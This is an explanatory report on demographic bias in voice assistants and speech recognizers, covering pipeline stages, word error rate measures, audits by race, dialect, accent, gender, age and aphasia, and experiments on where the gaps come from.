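# Demographic bias in consumer voice systems: speech recognition, emotion recognition and mitigation

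## How voice systems work and how unequal performance is measured

Consumer voice systems show demographic bias when they work better for some groups of speakers than for others. These systems include voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, dictation, automatic captions, and chatbots that hold a spoken conversation. Researchers compare performance by race or ethnicity, dialect, accent, first language, gender and age, and by conditions that affect speech, such as stuttering. Newer software makes fewer errors overall, but the differences persist. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognizers on recordings of Americans reading prompted sentences, and all nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers.

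Much of this research concerns speech recognition, the software that turns recorded speech into text, partly because a transcript is easy to score. But recognition is only one stage of a voice system, and a product can fail a speaker at any stage.

### One request, from wake word to reply

*Voila* (2025), a paper on voice models, describes the classic sequence for Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. The device detects the phrase that addresses it, converts the speech to text, works out from the text what the user wants (for example, a fifteen-minute timer), composes an answer and reads it aloud in a synthetic voice.

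A small program continuously checks the microphone signal for the wake word, the phrase that makes a device start listening. For Siri, Apple does this in stages. A low-power detector, set to miss as few genuine calls as possible, discards audio that lacks the phrase, and a larger model re-scores the rest. On a personal device, another component compares the voice with a profile built from five sentences the owner spoke during set-up, and a final check on the whole utterance can cancel the activation. The system can fail by waking when nobody called it (Apple's examples of near-misses are "seriously" and "cereal") or by not responding when the user calls. Each check against false activations can also reject a genuine call, and this presumably happens more often to speakers whose pronunciation is far from that of the training voices. Scoring transcripts doesn't reveal these rejections, because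 a request that doesn't wake the device produces no transcript.

Once awake, the device must judge from a pause whether the speaker has finished, which is called endpointing. *Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent for conversations among several people, ends a turn after 500 milliseconds of silence. Commercial endpointers also consider the words so far, since a speaker is unlikely to stop after "set a timer for". Both approaches use a threshold, and lowering it makes the device respond sooner but cut more people off. A user who is cut off while pausing before "fifteen" is asked how long the timer should run, or gets no timer at all. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an Apple endpointer with a threshold that cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. It cut off an average of 23.8% among 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter.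 *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, points out that endpointing can disadvantage a speaker even if the recognizer would have got every word right. Dictation mostly avoids the problem because people usually start and stop it with a button.

Most systems begin transcribing speech while the person is still talking. A recognition error can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". On a device with a screen, the user can see the mistake and fix it, but a smart speaker user may not notice until a timer fails to ring.

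The text then goes to a component that interprets it. Older assistants matched it against a fixed list of intents, such as setting a timer or playing a song, while newer ones pass it to a language model. In *Homebot* (2026), a home assistant of the newer kind, the finished transcript goes to the same agent that handles typed messages. Interpretation can make up for many recognition errors. For example, "Set a time for fifteen minutes" is almost certainly a request for a timer. Lea and colleagues found that for people with a severe stutter, Apple's recognizer had a word error rate of 49.2%, but the assistant picked the wrong action for only 18.4% of requests. If the recognizer mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", however, nothing in the text reveals the mistake, because a fifty-minute timer is a reasonable request. The user then sees the assistant carry out the wrong command with no sign of uncertainty.

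The last stage is the spoken reply. If the synthetic voice repeats the duration, the user may catch the error, but the correction must pass through the same chain, including the stage that failed. Most practical spoken dialogue systems still work as such a chain, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), and the delays of the separate stages add up to far more than the sub-second timing of human turn-taking. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the silence threshold short, which makes the system more likely to cut off speakers who pause.

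Some products add emotion recognition, which assigns an emotion label or score to a speaker from the sound of the voice. It needs the audio because a transcript leaves out intonation. If the software scores a tired voice as angry, the user may get an oddly soothing answer or notice nothing, and there is no text on the screen to correct.

### Three designs of recognizer

Three designs of speech recognizer are now in use, and Ginjala and colleagues chose their nine models to cover all three. Each design has an encoder, which turns the recording into a sequence of numerical vectors, each representing a short slice of audio. The designs differ in how they turn those vectors into words.

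The simplest speech recognition design maps sound directly to characters. For each short slice of audio, the model computes a probability for each letter and for a "blank" symbol. Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "t t _ i m m e" becomes "time". Engineers call this method connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Wav2Vec2-large, the example in the comparison, has no separate component that models which words tend to follow which. It therefore has little other information to use when the sound is unclear, and its mistakes often resemble bad phonetic spelling.

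Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, adds a decoder, the part that produces the text. OpenAI trained the encoder and decoder together on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts. The decoder writes the text piece by piece, basing each new piece on both the audio and the words already written. Whisper therefore learns from its transcripts which wordings are likely, which helps it recognize a mumbled "timer" after "set a". But the decoder can also keep producing plausible text when the audio gives it little support. Text that corresponds to nothing the speaker said is called a hallucination. Ginjala and colleagues found that a version of Whisper transcribed an Indian-accented reading of "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". An error like this is harder to spot than a garbled spelling because it reads as ordinary English.

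In the newest design, the encoder feeds a language model that was first trained on large amounts of text. Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Granite Speech work this way. A connecting stage converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take and compresses them, lightly in Qwen3-ASR and heavily in Granite. Ginjala and colleagues did not find wider racial gaps in this design than in Whisper, though there is reason to worry about them. A language model trained mostly on standard written English might "correct" people who speak other varieties. In African American English, a rule-governed variety spoken by many but not all Black Americans, "she be working" means that she works habitually. A decoder that strongly favors standard wording could easily rewrite it as "she's been working", which means something different.

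On clean audiobook recordings, the usual benchmark, the designs performed almost equally well, with all nine models getting between 1.5% and 3.5% of words wrong. On the prompted sentences, which a more varied group of Americans recorded on mobile devices, error rates ranged from 4.7% for the larger Qwen3-ASR model to 32.2% for Wav2Vec2-large. A single benchmark figure is therefore a poor guide to what a given customer will experience, even before accounting for the customer's demographic group.

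### Speech language models and shared foundations

A speech language model takes speech as input and answers in text or speech, without an intermediate transcript. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design as an encoder, a connecting stage, a language model and, in products that talk back, a component that turns the model's output into sound. This design is attractive partly because it is faster and partly because it keeps information that a transcript loses, such as the tone that often conveys sarcasm. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue models, names OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model as the first direct model that could both reply in fluent speech and analyze a speaker's emotion and intonation.

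Direct models also process the speaker's accent, apparent age and apparent gender along with the words. In a chain, two people whose words are transcribed identically give the language model identical input, unless the product passes along who is speaking. In a direct model, their input always differs, so the voice itself can influence the answer. Failures are also harder to spot in a direct model. The user hears a reply to a question nobody asked, with no transcript to show where the error occurred, and a researcher has to score the answers instead of counting wrong words. It is still too early to call chains obsolete, because *X-Talk* (2025) presents a carefully built chain that matches or beats direct models.

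Both arrangements often rely on a speech foundation model, a large model trained on broad speech data and reused in many products. Examples include Whisper and the self-supervised models HuBERT and WavLM, which learned from audio without transcripts. A team that wants an emotion classifier or a captioning tool can take the encoder from such a model and add a small component for its own task. According to Arora and colleagues, developers of speech language models usually leave the encoder unchanged after its original training. If an encoder gives two vowels nearly the same vector when speakers with a certain accent pronounce them, the captioning tool, assistant and emotion classifier built on it all start with that ambiguity, and later components can only guess from context. The developers of these products may never have trained a speech component themselves. *Homebot*'s developers, for example,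 did not train its wake-word detector, recognizer or language model.

Large companies also reuse models within their own product lines. Apple uses one 20-billion-parameter model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, for both its more expressive synthetic voices and its more accurate dictation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* states that the model's whole family was distilled from Google's Gemini models, meaning that it was trained on their outputs. Weaknesses in Gemini could in principle pass to Apple's models this way, though this is conjecture. Apple limits the better dictation to its newer and more expensive devices, such as the iPhone 17 Pro and recent Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory (Apple, 2026), so two people with the same accent can get different error rates because one of them bought a cheaper phone.

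A voice product may inherit bias from its underlying speech model, but not necessarily, so each product team has to test for it. Lin and colleagues cite a large evaluation of emotion recognition in which bias in the speech model and unequal accuracy in the finished classifier did not reliably occur together.

### Word error rate

The standard score for a recognizer is the word error rate, or WER. Someone first writes down what the speaker said. Software then lines up the recognizer's output with this reference transcript so as to need as few corrections as possible, and counts them:

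WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words actually spoken. If a recognizer transcribes "set a timer for fifteen minutes in the kitchen please" as "set a time for fifty minutes in kitchen please", it has substituted "time" for "timer" and "fifty" for "fifteen", and deleted "the". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 0.3, or 30%.

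The formula gives all three errors equal weight, but they affect the person cooking very differently. Losing "the" does no harm, and "time" for "timer" probably does none either if a capable language model reads the text. "Fifty" sets the timer wrong and ruins the dinner. For assistants, researchers therefore sometimes also report an intent error rate, which is the share of requests that lead to the wrong action. In dictation, small errors matter more because the user wants the exact words and has to correct each mistake by hand.

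WER can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop music" and the transcript reads "stop the music now please thank you", the system has inserted five words where only two were spoken, so the WER is 250%. A few hallucinated passages can therefore raise a whole group's average WER, even if most of the group's recordings were transcribed well.

Evaluators must also decide what the reference transcript should contain. If a person who stutters says "a- a- add apples to my grocery list", the reference may include the repetitions or only the sentence the person meant. Lea and colleagues divided the error count by the number of intended words, which suits a voice command. Lin and colleagues object that a reference stripped of every disfluency may not reflect how people who stutter want their speech to appear. The choice matters more as products edit what they transcribe. Apple, for example, now promises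 dictation as "polished text", with formatting added as the user speaks. Such edits may count as errors against a word-for-word reference even if the user likes them.

### Comparing groups

There are two common ways to compare WER across groups. The error gap is the difference between two groups' WERs, in percentage points. The max/min ratio is the worst-served group's WER divided by the best-served group's. One recognizer can be more unequal than another by the first measure but less unequal by the second, as the table shows with the invented recognizers A and B. The other two rows use the results by ethnicity from Ginjala and colleagues.

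| Recognizer | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Error gap | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 2.0 |
| B (invented) | 20% | 28% | 8 points | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | about 26% | 41.6% | about 15 points | 1.6 |

B is twice as unequal as A when measured by the gap, but A is more unequal when measured by the ratio, and both measures are valid. The gap counts extra wrong words, eight more in every hundred under B, which is roughly the extra work that falls on the worse-served group. The ratio shows how errors are divided between the groups, and it grows easily when the best-served group has very few errors. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine recognizers, but also the largest relative gap between Black and White speakers. Black customers would still be better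 off with it than with Wav2Vec2-large, which had a low ratio only because it served everyone badly. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report each group's error rate together with a relative measure, and publishing the ratio alone seems hard to justify.

The comparison changes again when the measure is how often a whole command is transcribed correctly. If each word failed independently of the others, recognizer A would transcribe a ten-word command correctly about 66% of the time for the better-served group and 43% for the other, a difference of 23 percentage points. For recognizer B, the figures would be 11% and 4%, a difference of only 7 points, because it would rarely transcribe a whole command correctly for either group. Real errors cluster, so the actual figures would differ, but a modest gap in word accuracy can produce a large gap in usable requests.

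Both measures also depend on how researchers draw the groups. Splitting a population more finely can raise the max/min ratio but never lower it, and small groups produce extreme values by chance. Ginjala and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 recordings and gave an uncertainty range for each rate. But recordings from one person resemble each other, so results from 500 clips of five speakers reflect those speakers more than their dialect. Averages can also hide large differences within a group. Lea and colleagues found an average WER of 19.8% across 91 people who stutter, but it was 4.8% for those with a mild stutter and ten times that for those with a severe one. Emotion classifiers choose among labels, so they need different fairness criteria.

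### Two types of harm, and the legal question

Lin and colleagues use a distinction that Barocas and others drew in 2017 between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm comes from worse service or lost opportunity. Examples include a voice assistant that needs three attempts to understand a user, a voice login that locks out a customer whose voice has aged, and an automatically scored job interview in which the software transcribes second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. Representational harm comes from treatment that demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Examples include software that sorts every voice into male or female and misclassifies a transgender caller, and a synthetic "accent" that the people it is meant to imitate hear as mockery.

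People who have to change how they talk before a device responds lose time, and some also conclude that nobody built the device with them in mind. Word error rate (WER) is a passable proxy for the lost time but almost useless for measuring the second harm, because it counts a word dropped from a caption and a word replaced with a slur as one error each.

An unequal error rate does not by itself show that a company has discriminated in the legal sense. That depends on the company's conduct and on whether the law covers the product, which traits it protects, and what justification the company can offer. For example, a recognizer may do much worse with one regional accent than another in a place where the law does not protect regional accent. A company can also discriminate against a single customer even when its error rates are identical across groups.

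## Audits of speech recognition on recordings of real speakers

An audit runs recordings of real people through a finished speech recognizer and compares the error rates of different groups. It needs no access to the software's internals, so outsiders can audit a company that does not cooperate. The weakness of an audit is that recorded speakers who differ in race or accent often also differ in where they live, what they talk about and what equipment recorded them, and all of these can change the word error rate (WER).

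### Five companies in 2019

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the best-known audit, tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded for other purposes. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina. The White speakers lived in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, both in California. The researchers extracted passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, and matched the two sets by age, gender and length. That left 2,141 passages from 73 Black speakers and the same number from 42 White speakers, 19.8 hours in all.

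Averaged over the five recognizers, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft's recognizer had the lowest rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Apple's rates may have been higher because its recognizer transcribed in real time, while the others apparently received the whole snippet before transcribing it. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong counts as unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the White speakers'.

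Race alone did not predict error rates. The median was 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington, but only 20% in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18%. To find out why, a linguist counted features of African American English in 150 snippets. Speakers used about one feature per five words in Princeville, one per 11 in Washington and one per 21 in Rochester. Error rates were higher in the cities where speakers used these features more often. However, the Rochester sample had only 13 speakers, too few to show whether its result is typical.

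The audit also did not establish whether its findings applied to Siri or Alexa. The researchers tested the companies' transcription services and, for Apple, the speech recognition available to iPhone apps. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*, they could not determine whether the assistants used the same recognizers because the companies did not disclose this.

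### Pronunciation or wording?

Speech recognizers of that period generally combined an acoustic model, trained on recordings, with a language model, trained on text, that estimated which words were likely to come next. Either model could have caused the gap, and Koenecke and colleagues tested the language model first.

Words missing from the software's vocabulary could not explain the gap between Black and White speakers. The researchers reconstructed each system's vocabulary from all the words in its transcripts. Google's contained 98.7% of the words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of those that White speakers said.

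Grammar was harder to test because the companies did not publish their language models. The researchers instead used public ones, including GPT-2, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations at each word, according to the model. Lower perplexity means more predictable wording. GPT-2's average was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for White speakers, so the Black speakers' sentences should have been slightly easier. But particular features of African American English did raise perplexity. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The average was probably lower for Black speakers partly because those in the sample used fewer different words.

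The researchers then found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a White speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The WER on these phrases, averaged across the five recognizers, was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for White speakers. Because the words were identical, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models, which they thought had likely been trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

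That conclusion is plausible, but the recordings may not be comparable even when the words are identical. Interviewers recorded Princeville on cassette tape in 2004 and the other places digitally a decade or more later. A muffled tape would raise the error rate on "and my mother was a" just as an unfamiliar vowel would, and Princeville had both the tapes and the most dialect features. Washington and Rochester are easier to compare because interviewers recorded both digitally in 2016. Washington had nearly twice the density of dialect features and a higher error rate, which supports the paper's explanation, though the comparison covers only two cities. The distinction between acoustic and language models also applies less well to current software, because recognizers like Whisper use one network for both jobs.

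### Have the gaps closed since?

The five recognizers of 2019 are out of date. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer software had solved the problem. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including versions of Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. For each set, they measured the gap in WER between a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) and the accent with the highest average WER.

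The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince* in English. It shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those, which covers accents of the British Isles, the last few releases widened it again. Some individual changes were large. On one list of simple sentences, the WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper.

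Metzger and colleagues attribute this to what developers test. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports, only 12 accounted for accent diversity in any way, so a new release could perform much worse for Nkore speakers without anyone noticing. The study is less informative about any particular product, because Meta built MMS to cover over a thousand languages and Whisper's users never received it as an upgrade. Error rates can also fluctuate more for accents where they are already high. Still, if better software closed these gaps by itself, they should have narrowed more clearly over four years of releases.

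### Four groups from one region

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the largest weakness of the 2020 audit, which compared Black speakers from the East with White speakers from California. The 16 speakers in the 2025 study were all native English speakers and long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. Two men and two women came from each of four groups: African American, White, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State. Everyone read words in the frame "write ___ today", which gave about four hours of speech.

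| Recognizer | White | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Average of the four | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest error rate on three of the four companies' recognizers. On IBM's, they tied for lowest with African American speakers. The group with the highest error rate varied by company. Error rates also depended more on the company than on the speaker's group. Amazon's recognizer made fewer errors on every group than any of the other three made on White speakers.

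Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to vowels. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently while others merge them, and some merge "pin" and "pen". A recognizer that has mostly heard one pattern may pick the wrong word when it hears the other. The study's counts give this explanation only weak support. Apple's recognizer made 1,854 errors on African American speakers, and only 13 coincided with the three features the authors tabulated, one of which concerns consonants. With four people in a group, one unusual voice can also shift the average substantially. The paper appeared at a conference in May 2026, but its tests date from 2022, so the companies have had years to replace the software tested.

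### Second-language and Appalachian accents

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (accepted by *TESOL Quarterly* for 2026) tested how accurately Siri and Google Assistant transcribed three sets of recordings: 12 speakers of Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African English; 60 read-aloud samples from the same backgrounds; and 40 answers from the TOEFL English exam by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The assistants' accuracy varied with the speaker's first language. Five human experts also transcribed the exam answers, and their accuracy did not vary with first language.

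Kang (2026), who co-wrote the study, gave more detail in a talk, *L2 Intelligibility in the Contexts of AI and Globalization*. On the 60 read-aloud samples, the assistants had a high WER for Chinese accents and low ones for Indian and Spanish accents. Expert listeners had confirmed that the samples were highly intelligible by transcribing them with at least 85% accuracy. Without that check, a company could reply that the speakers were unclear. But experts in second-language speech probably understand accents better than most listeners, so the comparison sets a demanding standard. The good result for Indian accents may not carry over to other software, since Whisper has had trouble with them.

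Native speakers can have similar difficulties. For *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) recorded people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another standard passage. They tested how well DARLA, an automated tool linguists use to analyze vowels, identified the speakers' vowels. DARLA made more errors on the Tennessee speakers, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of those errors to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of changes in which, for example, the vowels of "bait" and "bet" move toward each other's positions.

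This study gives more direct evidence about vowels than the Pacific Northwest study, because the researchers compared the vowel each person produced with the vowel the software reported. It is poor evidence about phones and smart speakers, because DARLA makes too many errors to succeed as a consumer product. A related study, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, found that DARLA got 59.5% of words wrong for Southern English and 47.2% for the Midland English spoken farther north.

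### Are men or women served worse?

In the 2020 audit, the average word error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, but 21% for White men and 17% for White women. Gender differences vary across studies. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies in which women fared worse than men, four in which they fared better, and three in which the result depended on the subgroup.

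Gender gaps in error rates can be misleading because the men and women in a set of recordings often differ in other ways. In Fair-Speech, a public collection of smart-speaker commands from 593 paid speakers, the word error rate for men is about twice that for women, but the men are also far more likely to be Black. Herron and colleagues reran the analysis with three open recognizers and compared only men and women who were alike in age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. The overall gender gap faded. Gender may still matter, because in some of the matched subgroups the recognizers did much worse on women than on men, and in others much better.

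An audit of interviews is more likely than an audit of read sentences to find that speech recognition makes more errors for men than for women. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that men speak more informally in conversation, with shorter and more reduced pronunciations and more hesitations. The Black men in their sample also used more features of African American English than the Black women, about 13 per hundred words compared with 10. Reading from a script removes much of this difference in style.

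Different recognizers can also show opposite gender gaps on the same recordings. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two recognizers that write down speech sounds instead of words. They found no consistent gender gap in three collections of English speech. In a fourth collection, of African languages, one recognizer's error rate was 6.7 points higher for women, while the other's was 14.9 points higher for men. Only the gap against women was statistically significant, and the collection had few male samples. None of these studies alone is enough to conclude that speech recognition in general favors men or women.

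Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that Dutch speech recognizers were more accurate for women than for men. They also compared speakers from the Netherlands with speakers from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. According to Herron and colleagues, the gap between men and women was smallest among children, while the gap between the two regions was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults. An average for all women or all Flemish speakers would hide these patterns. However, splitting the sample so finely leaves fewer speakers in each group, and Herron and colleagues object that some of the study's conclusions rest on very few speakers.

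### Children and older adults

Studies agree much more about children, consistently finding that recognizers perform worse on their speech than on adults' speech. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites work in which this gap persisted across all sizes of Whisper. In the interviews with Black Americans that Saha and colleagues tested, error rates were higher for speakers under 20 than for any of the three older age groups.

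Results for older adults vary. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) cites a study with the highest accuracy at ages 28 to 36 and the highest error rates at 60 to 81, but other studies find no such decline in accuracy. Herron and colleagues propose comparing middle-aged groups as a check on audits. Voices change little in middle age, so a large difference between two such groups probably means that they differ in something besides age. In Fair-Speech, people aged 31 to 45 initially appeared to have the highest error rate of any age group, but the difference disappeared after controlling for the other characteristics.

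### Aphasia and invented text

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find words and can leave long pauses in speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper and found hallucinations in about 1% of the transcripts. Roughly 38% of the hallucinations were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations about someone. Hallucinations disproportionately affected people with aphasia, especially in recordings with long stretches without speech.

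In one example from *Careless Whisper*, a speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, then added several more, including one about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. WER does not distinguish a passage like this from harmless errors. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which proposes a fix, argues that reviewers can recognize and remove most hallucinations of this kind. That may be true when someone edits the transcript, but live captions appear without review.

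*CrisperWhisper* (2024) retested the same recordings with a version of Whisper designed to produce word-for-word transcripts. The model produced no harmful hallucinations, but it got stuck repeating text on 10 recordings. Its developers removed the repetitions by deleting any word with an estimated duration of less than 50 milliseconds.

Standard Whisper still produces text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which the large-v3 version did so for 40.3% of clips without speech. On a different set of clips, Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9%, which they cut to 27.3% by altering the encoder's output (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). These tests did not involve people with aphasia, but a long pause also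 gives the model sound without words, so the risk the 2024 study described probably remains for anyone who uses the unmodified model.

A follow-up by the same group, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found that recognition was also consistently worse for people with aphasia than for a control group. Mei and colleagues want audits to look for hallucinations specifically instead of relying on WER.

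### When the reference transcript counts dialect as error

An audit's fairness depends on the transcripts it treats as correct. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in their reference transcripts, because no recognizer spells out that pronunciation, and treated "gonna" and "going to" as the same. Without such rules, an audit would count errors even when a recognizer had identified every word correctly, and it would count more of them for some dialects than for others.

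Grammar is harder to score. If someone says "he a pastor" and the recognizer writes "he's a pastor", that counts as an error when the reference transcript is word for word. But if the transcriber has changed the reference to standard English, the recognizer's version counts as correct, and writing exactly what the person said would count as an error. An audit that uses such references could therefore give better scores to software that rewrites people's dialect.

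Scoring individual sounds makes the problem worse. Saha and colleagues generated their reference pronunciations automatically from written transcripts. These references were standard pronunciations, so a recognizer that correctly transcribed a regional vowel could be marked wrong. They also tried a score that ignored substitutions between similar sounds. Error rates in English fell, but in a set of American voice commands, non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia still had higher error rates than nearly every group of native speakers. Scoring rules therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, although Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their list of similar sounds may be incomplete.

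### How many speakers an audit needs, and how to compare them

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers *n* that each group needs:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

In this formula, δ is the gap in WER that the audit should be able to detect, and σ is the typical spread between speakers within a group. The two z values depend on how sure the researchers want to be that they neither report a false gap nor miss a real one. With common z values, each group needs about 35 speakers if the spread is 15 points and the gap is 10 points. Halving the gap quadruples the number of speakers needed, so detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 140 per group.

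The 2020 audit easily meets this requirement for its main comparison, which had groups of 73 and 42 speakers and a gap of 16 points. The Pacific Northwest study had four speakers per group and a gap of 5 points between African American and White speakers. People reading word lists may differ from one another less than the formula's example assumes, but hardly by enough to make four speakers per group sufficient. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it adds no speakers.

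The recommended practice is to calculate an error rate for each speaker and then average across speakers, so that the most talkative people don't dominate the result. Researchers should also check whether the groups differ in background noise and in the difficulty of what they say, and compare people who differ in only one recorded characteristic. Applying this practice to Fair-Speech explained why native English speakers appeared to do no better than many non-native speakers. Black native speakers had the highest error rates in every model, which raised the average error rate for native speakers.

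Controlling for every difference between groups is not always right, as Herron and colleagues recognize. If one group uses its devices in noisier homes, an audit that removes the noise will underestimate how badly the product serves that group. Controlling for speaking style can have the same effect. Metzger and colleagues found gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences even with some of the latest systems, and about 20 points on unscripted speech, which is closer to how people dictate a message.

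Herron and colleagues also suggest dropping speakers with extreme error rates, since one person can distort a small group's average, but this recommendation is more questionable. Some extreme rates come from a broken microphone or a mislabeled file, but others come from people the software cannot understand, such as someone with a severe stutter, and dropping those people removes the worst failures from the audit. Reporting the results both with and without the extreme speakers would be safer.

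Even a statistically sound audit can become outdated, because a company can replace a cloud recognizer overnight without telling anyone. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* reports that published error rates for commercial services range from 3.8% to 45.0%, and that figures from different studies are not comparable because the recordings, test dates and rules for cleaning up transcripts differ. An audit therefore needs to state the test date and, where possible, the software version, and researchers who want to know whether a product has improved have to run the same recordings through it again.

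## Experiments on where recognition errors come from

Audits can show that a recognizer makes more errors for some groups, but rarely why. A product combines training recordings, transcripts, an encoder and a decoder, and any of these could cause the difference. To separate their effects, researchers have compared recognizers that differ in one part and examined encoders layer by layer.

### Candidate causes

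The most familiar explanation for recognition errors is that the training data contains too little speech from the affected group. A recognizer learns from examples which sounds go with which words, so if few examples come from children, it will recognize children's words poorly. Lin and colleagues report that broadcast news and web recordings, two common sources of training speech, contain more men than women. Standard collections also contain little speech from children, whose shorter vocal tracts give their voices a different pitch and resonance.

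Poorer microphones and rooms could produce a gap in error rates between groups even if everyone pronounced words identically. People with less money may record on cheap phones in echoing rooms, which gives the recognizer a worse signal. If most of a model's training recordings of a dialect come from bad microphones, the model may also learn the noise as part of the dialect. Telephone audio compression may contribute too, since Lin and colleagues cite evidence that it degrades women's speech more than men's.

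A third possible source of errors is the training transcripts. Transcribers may have typed "he's a pastor" when the speaker said "he a pastor". After many such examples, the recognizer will standardize grammar too, and its output will be marked wrong whenever the reference transcript keeps the speaker's own words. More recordings of dialect speakers would not help if the same transcribers handled them.

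Most modern decoders output tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Byte pair encoding, the usual way to build the list of tokens, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text. Words that are common in that text become single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces, so the decoder has to predict several tokens correctly to produce one word. According to *Beyond WER* (2025), languages that need longer token sequences may be harder for models to learn.

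Finally, a decoder that favors standard English may rewrite dialect wording such as "she be working", especially when the audio is unclear.

If the decoder were the main cause of the gap between groups, recognizers without a language model should have little or no gap, and those with the strongest language models should have the widest. If training speech were the main cause, the gap should shrink as developers add speech from the group with more recognition errors.

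### More speech, cleaner speech and different transcripts

Several of the experiments use Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,500 smart-speaker commands that Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) released for Meta in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*. People in the United States recorded the commands on mobile devices, for tasks such as playing music, sending messages and dictation. They responded in their own words to prompts, such as how they would search for a song, because the researchers thought that reading aloud would sound less natural.

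Veliche and colleagues tested two of Meta's recognizers on these recordings. One was trained on about 30,000 hours of transcribed video, and the other on more than 2 million hours, most of it transcribed by other models. The word error rate (WER) was 14.2% with the first recognizer and 4.9% with the second for Black speakers, compared with 6.3% and 4.0% for White speakers. Training on more speech therefore seems to help a great deal, although the second recognizer was also nearly six times as large, which could explain part of the improvement. Using a statistical model that accounted for differences between individual speakers, the researchers estimated that the second recognizer's error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers as for White speakers.

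Training on speech from the affected group also helps. When Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) further trained a recognizer on Black speech, the gap between Black and White tutors narrowed but did not close.

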